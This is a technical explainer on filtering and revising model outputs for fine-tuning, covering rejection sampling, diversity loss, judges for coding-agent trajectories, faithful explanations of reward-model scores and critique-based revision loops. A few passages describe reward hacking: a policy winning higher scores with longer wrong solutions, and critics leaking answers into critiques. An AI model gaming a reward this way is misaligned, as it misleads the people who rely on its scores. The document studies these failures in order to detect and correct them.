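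| Rule | Hard prompts | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Few examples or none | Every accepted kind of answer, mostly on easy prompts |
| Top share per prompt | As many examples as easy prompts, even if all are bad | Several answers per prompt |
| Best-of-n | One example each, even if it is bad | One answer per prompt, narrower as n grows |
| Threshold with a quota per prompt | A full quota, up to the sampling limit | Several accepted answers per prompt |

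Keeping a fixed share of the highest-scoring outputs limits how far the policy shifts. Keeping the top 4 of 16 moves it at most 1.39 nats, compared with up to 1.84 for keeping only the best. This method still needs a minimum score when many prompts have no good outputs. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains agents to do machine-learning research, a relative cut-off on standardized scores did worse than keeping only the trajectories that beat a baseline program. Lowering the threshold gave more data but noisier trajectories.

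Lambert recommends training a second model on the same number of randomly chosen outputs, whatever selection rule is used. If the model trained on the outputs selected by score does no better, the scores aren't helping on those prompts.

### When selection makes outputs too similar

Any good filter reduces variety, because it removes many different kinds of mistake. Losing variety among the good outputs is what does harm. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the two kinds of loss separately in Olmo 3, a family of open models. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, both among all the answers and among only the correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 38% on short Python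 programs.

The training data seemed to matter more than the method. One branch of Olmo 3 learned from 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, and lost 62% of the base model's diversity in that step. Another branch started from this narrowed model, but after fine-tuning on data from more varied sources it was only 38% less diverse than the base model. The training data came from teachers rather than from the model's own filtered outputs, so these percentages show how much diversity a narrow training set can remove, but not how much a filter would. In creative writing, both branches ended up 63% less diverse than the base model, yet a judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A filter that scores one story at a time would not detect this loss.

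Theory favours filtered fine-tuning over reinforcement learning when a model gets many attempts at each problem, and some experiments support this. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language that checks them automatically. The starting model succeeded on 55.3% of single attempts and solved 86.5% of the 200 test problems at least once in 256 attempts. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised single-attempt success to 70.0% but lowered the share of problems solved in 256 attempts to 81.0%. A forward-KL method solved 88.0% in 256 attempts, but it draws new samples as the policy changes, and the experiments did not include ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In *ProofOptimizer* (2025), on shortening proofs, repeated rounds of filtered fine-tuning gave a better result than reinforcement learning with 32 attempts but a worse one with a single attempt.

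Rath (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, found the opposite on hard maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning significantly reduced the number of problems the model solved, while GRPO left it about the same. The selection rule may explain this, because Rath kept only the shortest correct solution to each problem. Forward KL encourages a policy to cover everything in its target, but a target with one short solution per problem has little variety.

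Repeating the process can make the narrowing worse. In *No Model Required* (2026), six rounds of fine-tuning a model on its own unfiltered outputs left its text with 0.79 bits of information per word. With a filter sensitive to repeated phrases, the figure was 1.43. With another filter, which ranked texts by how surprising their individual tokens were, it was only 1.16. After one round of training, the standard deviation of the second filter's scores fell from 2.17 to 0.13, so its selections were almost random. Developers who run several rounds can detect this problem by checking the spread of the scores as well as their average.

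### Keeping whole agent trajectories

For coding agents, a common rule is to keep a trajectory if the final code passes its tests. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Marathoner* for tasks that take hours, which they built from large changes to GitHub projects. They had a strong model, Kimi K3, attempt the tasks, fine-tuned their own model on only the attempts that passed every test, and then continued with reinforcement learning. The rule also helps filter out broken tasks, because a passing attempt is evidence that the task can be done.

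Tests check only the result. An agent that edits the wrong file, repeats a failed command six times and eventually recovers gets the same score of 1 as an agent that fixed the bug directly, while an agent that diagnoses the problem carefully but then makes a typo gets a 0.

Some developers therefore also score the process. *ClawTrack* (2026) requires a correct outcome and an average process score of at least 0.65. *SoftwareGym* (2026), on agents that operate desktop software, has no known answers to check against, so one judge scores the final state from the last few messages and screenshots, and another scores the whole process. A trajectory needs at least 0.8 from both. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses a judge that reads the complete record of a trajectory, without access to any tests, and decides whether to keep the trajectory.

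Using a language model to judge whole trajectories is affordable. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) describes a GPT-4o judge that scores coding trajectories from 1 to 5 on qualities such as planning and reflection, without seeing the correct patch or the test results. Judging all 258,134 trajectories in the collection would cost about $18,600, or seven cents each.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), in which agents learn to fine-tune other language models, directly compares selecting trajectories by the agent's behaviour with selecting them by outcome. Selecting by behaviour gave an overall score of 30.66, and selecting by outcome gave 26.13. Outcome selection improved results in eight of twelve settings, compared with seven for behaviour selection. But in two settings the agent trained with outcome selection never completed a successful run, which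 probably lowered its overall score.

### Choosing each action with a judge

All of these filters wait until the agent has finished. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, describe a filter developed at ByteDance that works during the attempt:

1. The agent proposes N possible next actions, each a single tool call. N is 3 or 5.
2. A judge scores each action and picks the best one.
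3. The system runs that action, adds the result to the history and discards the others.
4. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes or reaches 20 turns.
5. The trajectory enters the training set only if the final code passes all its tests.

The judge gives each action 0 to 4 points on four rubrics with equal weight:

- **Workflow.** Does the action fit the recommended order of work: run the existing tests, find the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the bug, fix it and test again?
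- **Information gain.** Is the result likely to help find the cause or make the fix?
- **Strategy.** Does the action use what the agent has already learned and bring it closer to a solution?
- **Error control.** Does the action avoid syntax errors, repeated failures and irrelevant work?

The judge's prompt also contains the task, the full history and the true patch, meaning the code change that actually fixed the bug.

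In a second version, the agent produces three continuations of five or seven turns each from the same point, and the judge compares them in pairs. The continuation with the most wins becomes part of the trajectory. The judge can see what the actions led to, and the continuations differ more from each other, but any bad action in the winning continuation stays in the trajectory.

Selecting at every turn can shift a policy much more than selecting once. Best-of-3 sampling shifts it by at most 0.43 nats of KL divergence, but these shifts add up over turns. Huang and colleagues sampled three candidates per turn and collected trajectories that averaged 16 turns, which allows a shift of up to 6.9 nats before the tests remove any trajectories. The actual shift is probably much smaller because an agent's candidates often repeat the same action. Still, the judge influences these trajectories far more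 than it would by picking the best of three finished ones.

Huang and colleagues started with Seed-OSS-36B, a model with 36 billion parameters, and used Seed-1.6-thinking as the judge. The training tasks came from three public collections of bug fixes, excluding those the model solved in all five trial attempts. Every training set had 500 trajectories. They tested the trained models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people have checked, and allowed 50 turns per issue.

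| How they collected the training data | Issues solved | Attempts with an avoidable error | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tests only | 36.6% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
| Judge picks among 3 actions | 39.3% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
| Judge picks among 5 actions | 42.6% | 27.8% | 32.0 |
| Judge picks among 3 segments of 7 turns | 40.2% | 28.2% | 33.8 |
| Judge picks among 3 segments of 5 turns | 40.5% | 27.4% | 33.8 |

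The trained agents also learned behaviors that the rubrics reward. For example, the share that ran tests rose from 81.7% with tests-only filtering to between 86.9% and 89.6% with the judge.

Huang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) found that two runs of one model on this benchmark could differ by up to 4.8 points. By that standard, the 2.7-point gain from three candidates could be noise, while the 6-point gain from five is harder to dismiss. That all four judge-filtered models beat the tests-only model also supports a real gain. But the judge-filtered sets took more sampling per trajectory, and Huang and colleagues don't test tests-only filtering with the same compute.

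Huang and colleagues then tried the method on a model stronger than the judge, which solves 43% of the issues when it works as the agent. They added 500 trajectories from Claude Opus 4 to the starting model's fine-tuning data, which raised its score to 48.0%. Training on trajectories filtered by tests alone gave 46.8%, and training on trajectories where the judge picked among three actions gave 50.6%. The gain over the starting model is only 2.6 points, and the rate of avoidable errors did not improve. If the result holds up, a judge can help train a model that is better than the judge at the task.

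### Why the true patch matters

Huang and colleagues conclude that a judge needs only basic skill at checking work, not skill at doing it, but their judge could see the correct patch. The patch shows which files and lines need to change, so the judge can recognize a promising action without working out the cause of the bug. They credit the patch with helping the judge favour actions that make real progress. They did not run the experiment without it, so their results don't show how much of the gain depends on it.

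Developers can use the method on past bugs that already have a patch. For a new feature, an open research question or a customer's unsolved problem, no patch exists, so the judge would have to work out which direction is right, which is much closer to doing the task itself. The experiment with the stronger model is therefore weak evidence that a less capable judge could supervise open-ended work.

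Hindsight can also affect the training examples. Suppose the history gives an agent equal reason to open either of two files. A judge that is shown the patch will always pick the action that opens the file with the bug. The resulting trajectories look insightful, but the policy can't learn to make the same choice because the text it sees at test time won't contain the reason for it. The problem is limited because the policy generated all the actions, but it grows with the number of candidates.

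If no reference solution exists, developers could have a stronger model write one, or show the judge the result of each action, as the segment version does. They should test the judge under the conditions in which it will be used. Slinko and colleagues did this with a judge that saw neither the patch nor the test results, and it found only 28% of the harmful steps among 444 that people had labelled.

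### Keeping the good steps of a failed attempt

On hard tasks, a filter that requires success discards most of the data. In SWE-smith, a public collection of about 25,000 coding-agent trajectories, 61% are failures. Slinko and colleagues at JetBrains read 20 failed trajectories and judged at most 24% of the steps to be mistakes. The rest were useful or harmless, such as finding files and reproducing the bug.

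Their method, Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, trains on failed trajectories but skips the harmful steps. A critic, which is a language model that reads the whole trajectory once, labels each step good, unnecessary or harmful. Each step $t$ of trajectory $i$ then gets a weight $w_{i,t}$ in the fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \sum_t w_{i,t} \sum_j \log \pi_\theta\left(a_{i,t,j} \mid \text{everything before it}\right)$$

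Here $a_{i,t,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the agent's action. Harmful steps get a weight of 0 and all others get 1. Every step in a successful trajectory gets 1.

The model still reads the harmful step but isn't trained to produce it. If the agent introduces a bug at step 5 and fixes it at step 7, the model learns to make the fix after seeing the bug. JetBrains Research's article on the method, *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, mentions two alternatives. Cutting the trajectory off at the first mistake would lose the recovery, and deleting the mistakes would create a history that never happened. Another option is to rewrite the bad steps, but that requires generating new text.

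Slinko and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on trajectories from a stronger teacher model, using 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures from SWE-smith. Claude 4 Sonnet was the critic. Labelling the failures cost 660 dollars, about 13 cents each, and marked 7.1% of their steps as harmful. They ran each trained model seven times on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training data | Average issues solved | Solved at least once in seven runs |
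|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | Not reported |
| Failures | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| Successes and failures | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Failures without harmful steps | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Successes | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Successes, and failures without harmful steps | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Both without harmful steps | 29.4% | 41.2% |

The two rows for failures alone average three and two training runs respectively.

Most of the improvement came simply from imitating the teacher. Even training on the teacher's unfiltered failures raised the score from 7.0% to 28.5%, presumably because the student learned how to use the tools. A policy that trains on its own failed attempts would not get this benefit, since it already behaves that way.

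Step rejection scored 1.3 points higher than training on successes alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. Training noise may account for some of this small gain, because models trained with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. The share of issues solved at least once did not change, so the model became more reliable without solving a wider range of issues.

Step rejection also had twice as many trajectories in the comparison. SWE-smith has nearly 10,000 successes, and Slinko and colleagues used 5,000 of them. Their result shows that cleaned-up failures are worth adding to a fixed number of successes, but not whether 5,000 more successes would have worked better. Step rejection makes the most sense when successes are scarce, which is also when the critic's task is likely to be hardest.

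The critic missed 72% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it labelled harmful were not harmful. Removing the steps it flagged still helped on failed trajectories. On successful ones it seems to have hurt, since the score fell from 32.2% to 29.4% when Slinko and colleagues removed flagged steps from those too. They don't explain the drop, but a step in a successful attempt is more likely to have been useful, so false alarms may do more harm there.

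*Iris* (2026), which describes a search agent, filters successful trajectories more cautiously. It first removes wrong answers, endless loops and questions that took too few searches. A judge that can see the correct answer then checks each remaining turn, and the pipeline excludes at most 10% of the turns in any trajectory from the loss. This limit makes sense for any step-level filter whose judge wrongly flags many turns.

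## Having a judge explain a score

To get the critique for the revision step, developers can have one judge write a critique and then give its own score, or have a reward model give the score and a separate judge explain it. The five-step pipeline uses a separate judge.

When one judge writes both the critique and the score, it predicts the score from text that includes the critique. The critique can therefore affect the score, but it may not. The scores of DeepSeek's hybrid evaluator, for example, hardly changed when its critiques did. A judge can evidently also reach good verdicts without writing readable reasons. In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to replace its written assessment with a much shorter sequence of internal vectors. With a majority vote of five runs, it averaged 69.0% across eight benchmark domains, compared with 68.1% for a judge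 trained on the same data that wrote out its assessments.

A separate judge, like the one in the salt example, can only guess why the reward model gave a particular score. An explanation is faithful if it names something that affected the score, so an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two wrong answers to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. The first shows two steps of working and ends with v = 24. The second just states that v = 4, with 95% confidence. The reward model scored the first answer 4.8 and the second 2.4. A judge asked to explain the gap might write that the first answer has better algebra, which sounds reasonable but doesn't explain the score.

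### Changing one trait and scoring again

The way to test an explanation is to change only the trait it names and run the same reward model again. He and colleagues do this in both directions. Let $y_H$ be the higher-scoring answer, $y_L$ the lower-scoring one and $m$ the trait. An editing model adds the trait to $y_L$ and removes it from $y_H$, leaving everything else as it was, including any mistakes. The changes in score are

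$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = r(x, y_L^{+m}) - r(x, y_L), \qquad \Delta_{\text{remove}} = r(x, y_H^{-m}) - r(x, y_H)$$

If the judge's explanation is right, adding the trait should raise an answer's score and removing it should lower the score. For the equation, the trait was step-by-step working. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, a little over half of the original gap. Removing them from the worked answer lowered its score by 3.6, to below the short answer's. The reward model heavily rewarded visible working, even though the working was wrong.

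The test only works if the edit changes only the trait named in the explanation. In another example, the question is why cattle can fly, and the trait is answering directly before giving context. The low-scoring answer contradicts itself about whether cattle can fly. The editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But this edit also corrects the answer, so correctness could explain the rise. Removing the trait from an answer that scored 7.1 was a cleaner test, because the edit kept the facts and moved the conclusion after the reasons. The score fell to 5.8.

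Scores can also change when an edit doesn't affect the trait being judged. Scoring a few neutral paraphrases would show how large these changes are, and developers can use the same kind of edits to audit a whole filter.

### Training a model to write faithful explanations

He and colleagues used the editing test to create training data. They first fine-tuned small language models on about 4,800 sets of explanations written by GPT-4o. Each model then wrote several candidate explanations for 4,000 pairs of answers. Explanations that passed the test in both directions became the preferred examples for DPO, and an equal number of the others became the rejected ones. The trained explainer needs no edits when it explains a new pair.

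They tested it on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. The table gives the share that passed in both directions when the explainer had 4 billion parameters.

| Reward model to explain | GPT-4o | Explainer before DPO | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

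The improvement seems real. Three training runs on RM-Mistral gave similar results, and each beat GPT-4o by a statistically significant margin. But more than half of the explanations still failed, and the test is lenient because any movement in the right direction counts as a pass. If edits moved scores up or down at random, up to a quarter of the explanations would pass.

In another measurement, a language model read each explanation and chose the answer that fitted it better. For explanations of FsfairX's scores, it chose the higher-scoring answer 91.6% of the time, although fewer than half of those explanations passed both edits. Many of them described a real difference between the answers that didn't reliably move the scores.

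He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the reward models. They identified six suspicious traits in RM-Mistral, including padding and needlessly formal wording. They added these traits to the worse answers in human comparisons and trained the reward model to keep scoring those answers lower. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary comparison data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the traits accounts for only 2.5 points of the gain.

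A faithful explanation of a score can be bad advice for revising the answer. The faithful explanation of the equation's scores amounts to "show more steps", and a policy that followed it could get higher scores by writing longer wrong solutions. The policy needs a critique of the algebra. Developers should therefore use faithful explanations to check the reward model and accurate critiques to improve the answers. If an accurate critique leads to a better answer with a lower score, the reward model is probably at fault.

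### Why a correct verdict can come with a wrong critique

A judge that compares two answers chooses between two verdicts, so a random guess is right half the time. Training that rewards only the verdict therefore also reinforces whatever critique came before a lucky guess. STaR had the same problem with multiple-choice questions.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) illustrates this with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge wrote that both were factually correct and chose the first for its structure. A human annotator also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. A policy that revised the second answer using the judge's critique would reorganise it and keep the errors.

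The Alibaba team compared judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3 and found that the critique was flawed in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. On maths problems, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning, because the answer to an open question is hard to guess.

These percentages are rough because Gemini 2.5 Pro made the comparisons and counted a critique as flawed if its main points didn't match the annotator's, even if the critique identified a different real problem. In a check on 49 examples, this kind of comparison matched the researchers' labels 45 times. When Gemini assessed the critiques without seeing the human ones, it matched only 36 times. So a second language model is a poor substitute for a human critique when checking a judge's reasons.

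Wang and colleagues at Alibaba then added the human critiques to the judge's reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[S(h, c) > 0.5] & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

$S(h,c)$ is an F1 score that measures how much the main points of the human critique $h$ and the judge's critique $c$ overlap. It falls when the judge misses the annotator's points or adds others. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. Most preference data have no human critiques, so a second model learns to predict the bonus for the rest and keeps learning as the judge changes.

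For a 7-billion-parameter judge, the bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The bonus also improved the critiques. When Gemini 2.5 Pro edited programs using only the judge's critiques, 87.2% of the results were correct, compared with 82.3% using critiques from a judge trained on verdicts alone. The judge trained with the bonus used words like "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, and words like "comprehensive" and "clear" less often, than the judge trained on verdicts alone.

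Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, give the judge partial credit for its critique. They used 60,000 preference pairs, of which only 12,000 had human critiques. One model learned from those critiques to list up to five points that a good critique of a given pair should make. Another model checked the judge's critique against the list and counted the points it covered correctly ($m$), missed ($u$) or got wrong ($e$). The score is

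$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that covers three points, misses one and makes one false claim scores 0.67. Without the false claim, it would score 0.75, so the judge does better to leave a point out than to make one up. The reward for a correct verdict is $1 + \lambda q$.

For a judge with 12 billion parameters, including $q$ in the reward cut the share of correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques from 25.8% to 17.1%. The full method averaged 70.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% when the reward used verdicts alone. Part of this gain came from other features, such as letting the judge revise an assessment when all its verdicts on a pair were wrong. In the same experiments, the Alibaba reward averaged 67.2%, no better than rewarding verdicts alone, so its benefit may depend on the model and the data.

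### A vague critique and a usable one

A critique can be accurate and still not help. The worked solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 adds 24 to both sides, writes 2v = 48, and concludes that v = 24. Here are two possible critiques:

- **Vague:** "The solution contains a calculation error. Check each step carefully and explain your reasoning more clearly."
- **Usable:** "After you add 24 to both sides, the left side is 2v + 26 and the right side is 24, but you wrote 2v = 48. Redo the solution from that line."

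Both critiques correctly reject the solution, so a reward based only on the verdict gives both the same score. But the vague critique would fit almost any failed maths solution, and its request for a clearer explanation could lead to a longer wrong answer. The usable critique identifies the faulty line and corrects it, leaving the policy to finish the solution.

Suppose the policy writes five revisions from each critique. With the vague critique, one revision is correct, three are no better than the original and one is worse. With the usable critique, four are correct and one is no better. These results are invented, but developers can measure the difference between critiques in the same way.

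### Rewarding a critic for the revisions

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, reward a critic, meaning a model that writes critiques, according to how often the revisions beat the original answer $y_0$. They call this critique utility and estimate it from $M$ revisions:

$$\text{CU}(c \mid y_0, x) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{PS}(y_j, y_0)$$

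PS is 1 if a judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The vague critique has a utility of 0.5 and the usable one 0.9. Training moves the critic from its starting distribution $p$ towards

$$p^*(c \mid y_0, x) \propto p(c \mid y_0, x)\, e^{\text{CU}(c \mid y_0, x)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ increases the effect of differences in utility. With $\beta = 0.2$, the usable critique would become about 7.4 times more probable relative to the vague one. The method needs a lot of sampling. For each answer, Yu and colleagues used four critiques and five revisions per critique, and compared each revision with the original in both orders, for a total of 40 comparisons.

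They tested the critics on a group of Llama models, which at first solved 17.1% of the problems in MATH, a standard benchmark. Revising without a critique raised the score to 22.9%, and revising with critiques from an untrained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters raised it to 25.4%. Training that critic on critique utility raised the score to 32.3%. Training it instead to write critiques that another language model preferred gave 21.9%, less than revising with no critique. On an easier maths benchmark, training on preferred critiques helped slightly, but training on utility helped much more.

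How much people liked the critiques was also a poor guide to how much the critiques improved the answers. In a study of 200 answers, evaluators preferred the utility-trained critic's critiques to those of a much larger untrained model by 50.5 percentage points, but preferred the resulting revisions by only 19.5 points. Against the critic trained on preferred critiques, the utility-trained critic's margins were 8.5 points for critiques and 20.5 for revisions.

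In maths, an answer key can replace the judge in checking revisions. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter critic on examples with correct verdicts. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American maths contest, its verdicts were 80.6% accurate, up from 51.8%. But revision raised the policy's success rate only from 14.4% to 15.0%, and the critic often located an error without explaining how to fix it.

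They then used reinforcement learning with a double reward:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R_j + \lambda R_r]$$

$R_j$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $R_r$ is the share of revisions that reach the right answer, and it counts only when the critic correctly rejects a wrong solution. With $\lambda = 1$, the vague critique of the equation gets a reward of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and the usable one gets 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

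Tang and colleagues first trained the critic on verdicts alone, which raised success after revision from 15.0% to 18.5%. Adding the revision reward in a second stage raised it to 21.2%. With a stronger base model, the revision reward added 1.2 points on the same contest and slightly lowered the results on two other test sets. A stronger policy may need only a correct verdict to find its own mistake. The second stage also gave the critics extra training, so the revision reward may not account for the whole gain.

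Both methods let a critic earn a high reward by solving the problem and putting the answer in its critique. Tang and colleagues removed such leaks from the fine-tuning data, but their reward does not penalize them. If the policy copies a leaked answer, it is then trained on the critic's solution, including any mistakes.

### Separating the critique's effect from a second try

A revision can also improve for reasons unrelated to the critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared three rewards for critics of creative writing and research reports. In the first, a judge rates the critique without seeing the revision. In the second, it compares the revision with the original without considering the critique. In the third, called TAIScore, the judge reads everything and gives one score:

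$$T(x, y_0, c, y_1) \in [1, 10]$$

Here $y_1$ is the revision. Before choosing the score, the judge rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the policy followed it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the result still fits the instructions. TAIScore therefore depends on both the critique and the gain, but it isn't a sum of the other two rewards. The critic writes four critiques of each answer and learns from their scores through GRPO.

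The policy, Qwen3-8B, initially scored 72.33 on WritingBench. Kim and colleagues measured the immediate gain from revision, then trained the policy with DPO to prefer the better revisions to its original answers.

| Source of the critique | Gain from revision | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 | Not tested |
| A generic critique | +1.01 | Not tested |
| A TAIScore critique of a different answer | +0.55 | Not tested |
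| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | +1.49 | 75.41 |
| Critic rewarded for the critique | +1.90 | 75.18 |
| Critic rewarded for the gain | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | +2.78 | 75.96 |

The generic critique improved revisions almost no more than a second try did, and a critique of the wrong answer made them worse than having no critique. TAIScore gave the largest gain from revision, but after training its lead over rewarding that gain shrank to 0.33 points. Kim and colleagues generated outputs three times from each trained policy but don't report repeated training runs for this comparison, so this small lead could be training noise. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained with the TAIScore critic on 35 of 50 prompts and the one trained with the 120-billion-parameter critic on 7. The evaluators did not compare the three rewards.

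Critics also worked better when they trained with the policy that would use their critiques. A critic trained with Qwen3-8B raised that policy's score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for one trained with a smaller Qwen model and 2.29 for one trained with a small Llama model. Kim and colleagues then alternated between training the critic and the policy for three rounds, which raised the final score from 75.96 to 76.72. A policy's mistakes change as it learns, so a critic that helped in the first round may be less useful later. Developers who can't retrain the critic every round can still repeat the comparisons with no critique and with mismatched critiques. These comparisons require only new revisions and a way to score them.

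## Revising, re-scoring and deciding what to keep

A critique helps training only if the policy turns it into a better output and the filter recognises the improvement. This pseudocode sets out the loop from the salt example, with an option for more than one round of revision:

```
for each prompt x:
    first = policy(x)
    first_score = score(x, first)
    if first_score >= MIN_SCORE:
        add (x, first) to the training set
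        go to the next prompt

    best, best_score = first, first_score
    repeat up to MAX_ROUNDS times:
        critique = judge(x, best)
        revision = policy(x, best, critique)
        revision_score = score(x, revision)
        if revision_score > best_score:
            best, best_score = revision, revision_score
        if best_score >= MIN_SCORE
           and best_score - first_score >= MIN_GAIN:
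            add (x, best) to the training set
            go to the next prompt
```

The salt example used a minimum score of 1.0 and a minimum gain of 0.5. A prompt whose revisions never meet both conditions adds nothing to the training set. The `score` function can be a mechanical check, a reward model or a judge, and this choice mostly determines how far developers can trust the loop.

### An early version with a reliable check

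Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran the loop in *Re-ReST* with one round of revision and used a mechanical check for scoring. An agent made three attempts at each training task. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the check compared the agent's answer with the known answer. For MBPP, a set of short Python problems, it ran unit tests. For ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it reported only success or failure.

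Attempts that passed the check went straight into the training set. A second model, the reflector, received each failed attempt with the feedback from the check and wrote one new attempt, which had to pass the same check. The agent then trained on both the original attempts that passed and the reflector's attempts that passed.

| Task | Before training | Trained on first attempts | Trained on first attempts and revisions | Training tasks solved, without and with revision |
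|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 20.0% | 27.6% | 29.6% | 37.1%, 50.8% |
| ALFWorld | 8.9% | 37.3% | 51.4% | 11.2%, 48.0% |
| MBPP | 48.6% | 54.5% | 56.4% | 66.9%, 77.3% |

Revision helped most on ALFWorld, where the agent rarely succeeded on its own and the number of solved training tasks more than quadrupled. The trained agent completed about 19 more of the 134 test tasks. The two-point gain on HotpotQA is ten questions out of 500, which could be chance.

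Revising also takes extra compute, so it should be compared with making more first attempts. Dou and colleagues let the agent make up to six first attempts per HotpotQA question, about as many as three attempts plus three revisions. The agent solved fewer training questions than it did with revision, and training on those solutions gave a worse model. Part of revision's advantage came from training the reflector on pairs of failed and successful attempts. With an untrained reflector, the HotpotQA score was 28.8%.

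Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on ground-truth feedback during training. If a reward model or a judge scores the revisions instead, some of the accepted ones will be bad.

### Which outputs to revise

Revising an output that already passes wastes compute, so most versions of the loop revise only failures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter reinforcement-learning method, Critique-GRPO, in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. The method samples several answers to each question and asks for revisions only if all of them are wrong.

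Training only on repaired failures can make a policy worse at what it already does well. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with critiques of its own pictures and skipped every picture that the critic accepted. The generator improved on prompts where it had scored 4 or less out of 10, but lost between 1 and 4 points out of 100 on the others. The pseudocode therefore also adds first attempts that pass to the training set, as Re-ReST did.

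### What the policy needs to see

Telling a model only that its answer is wrong does little to help it revise. Zhang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model, already trained with reinforcement learning, on the 29% of its training questions that it had failed in all four attempts. When told only that its solutions were wrong, the model corrected 7.1% of them. Adding the correct final answer did not help (6.9%), but with step-by-step critiques it corrected 55.4%.

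The policy can also learn from its other failures. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, selected 500 maths problems that Qwen-3-8B had failed four times and let it write four revisions of each:

| What the policy saw besides its failed solution | Problems solved at least once | Correct revisions |
|---|---|---|
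| A statement that the solution was wrong | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Its other failed solutions | 18.8% | 6.7% |
| A critique | 27.6% | 17.0% |
| A critique and its other failed solutions | 30.4% | 17.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the critiques. A model with 235 billion parameters wrote them, so some may have given the policy the solution instead of helping the policy find it.

The number of revision rounds matters less. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to write essays and reports, allowed three rounds, and most texts reached the target score within two or three. Each extra round also increases the risk that a noisy scorer will overrate a revision.

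### Who scores the revision

Even good critiques lead to some revisions that don't improve the answer. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo et al., 2026) trained a model to score an answer, explain the score, suggest a change and rewrite the answer. GPT-5 then scored each original and its rewrite against the same criterion, rating 73.2% of the rewrites higher, 20.1% the same and 6.7% lower. At these rates, if a pipeline kept every rewrite, about 27% of its training set would be no better than the original answers.

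The true share could be larger, because GPT-5 had also written the examples that taught the model how to rewrite. A scorer that had no part in the critique or the revision gives stronger evidence. The five-step pipeline partly separates these roles, since the judge writes the critique and the reward model scores the result, but the two may share a bias.

Wu and colleagues tested whether re-scoring is worth the extra work. Their critic lists the faults in a picture, and the system writes the corrections into a more explicit prompt. They compared training on every revised prompt with training only on those that pass a second check, in which the generator draws a new picture from the revised prompt and the critic must accept it. The new picture starts from the same random noise as the original, so any improvement is less likely to be due to chance.

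| Benchmark | Before training | Without re-scoring | With re-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (objects, counts and colours) | 0.747 | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| GenEval2 (a harder version) | 32.58 | 32.37 | 35.07 |
| Text inside pictures | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.790 |

Training without re-scoring slightly lowered two of the three results, while training with re-scoring raised all three. The differences are small and have no error bars. The generator also learned from the revised prompts, not the new pictures, so the experiment only indirectly supports re-scoring in language-model training.

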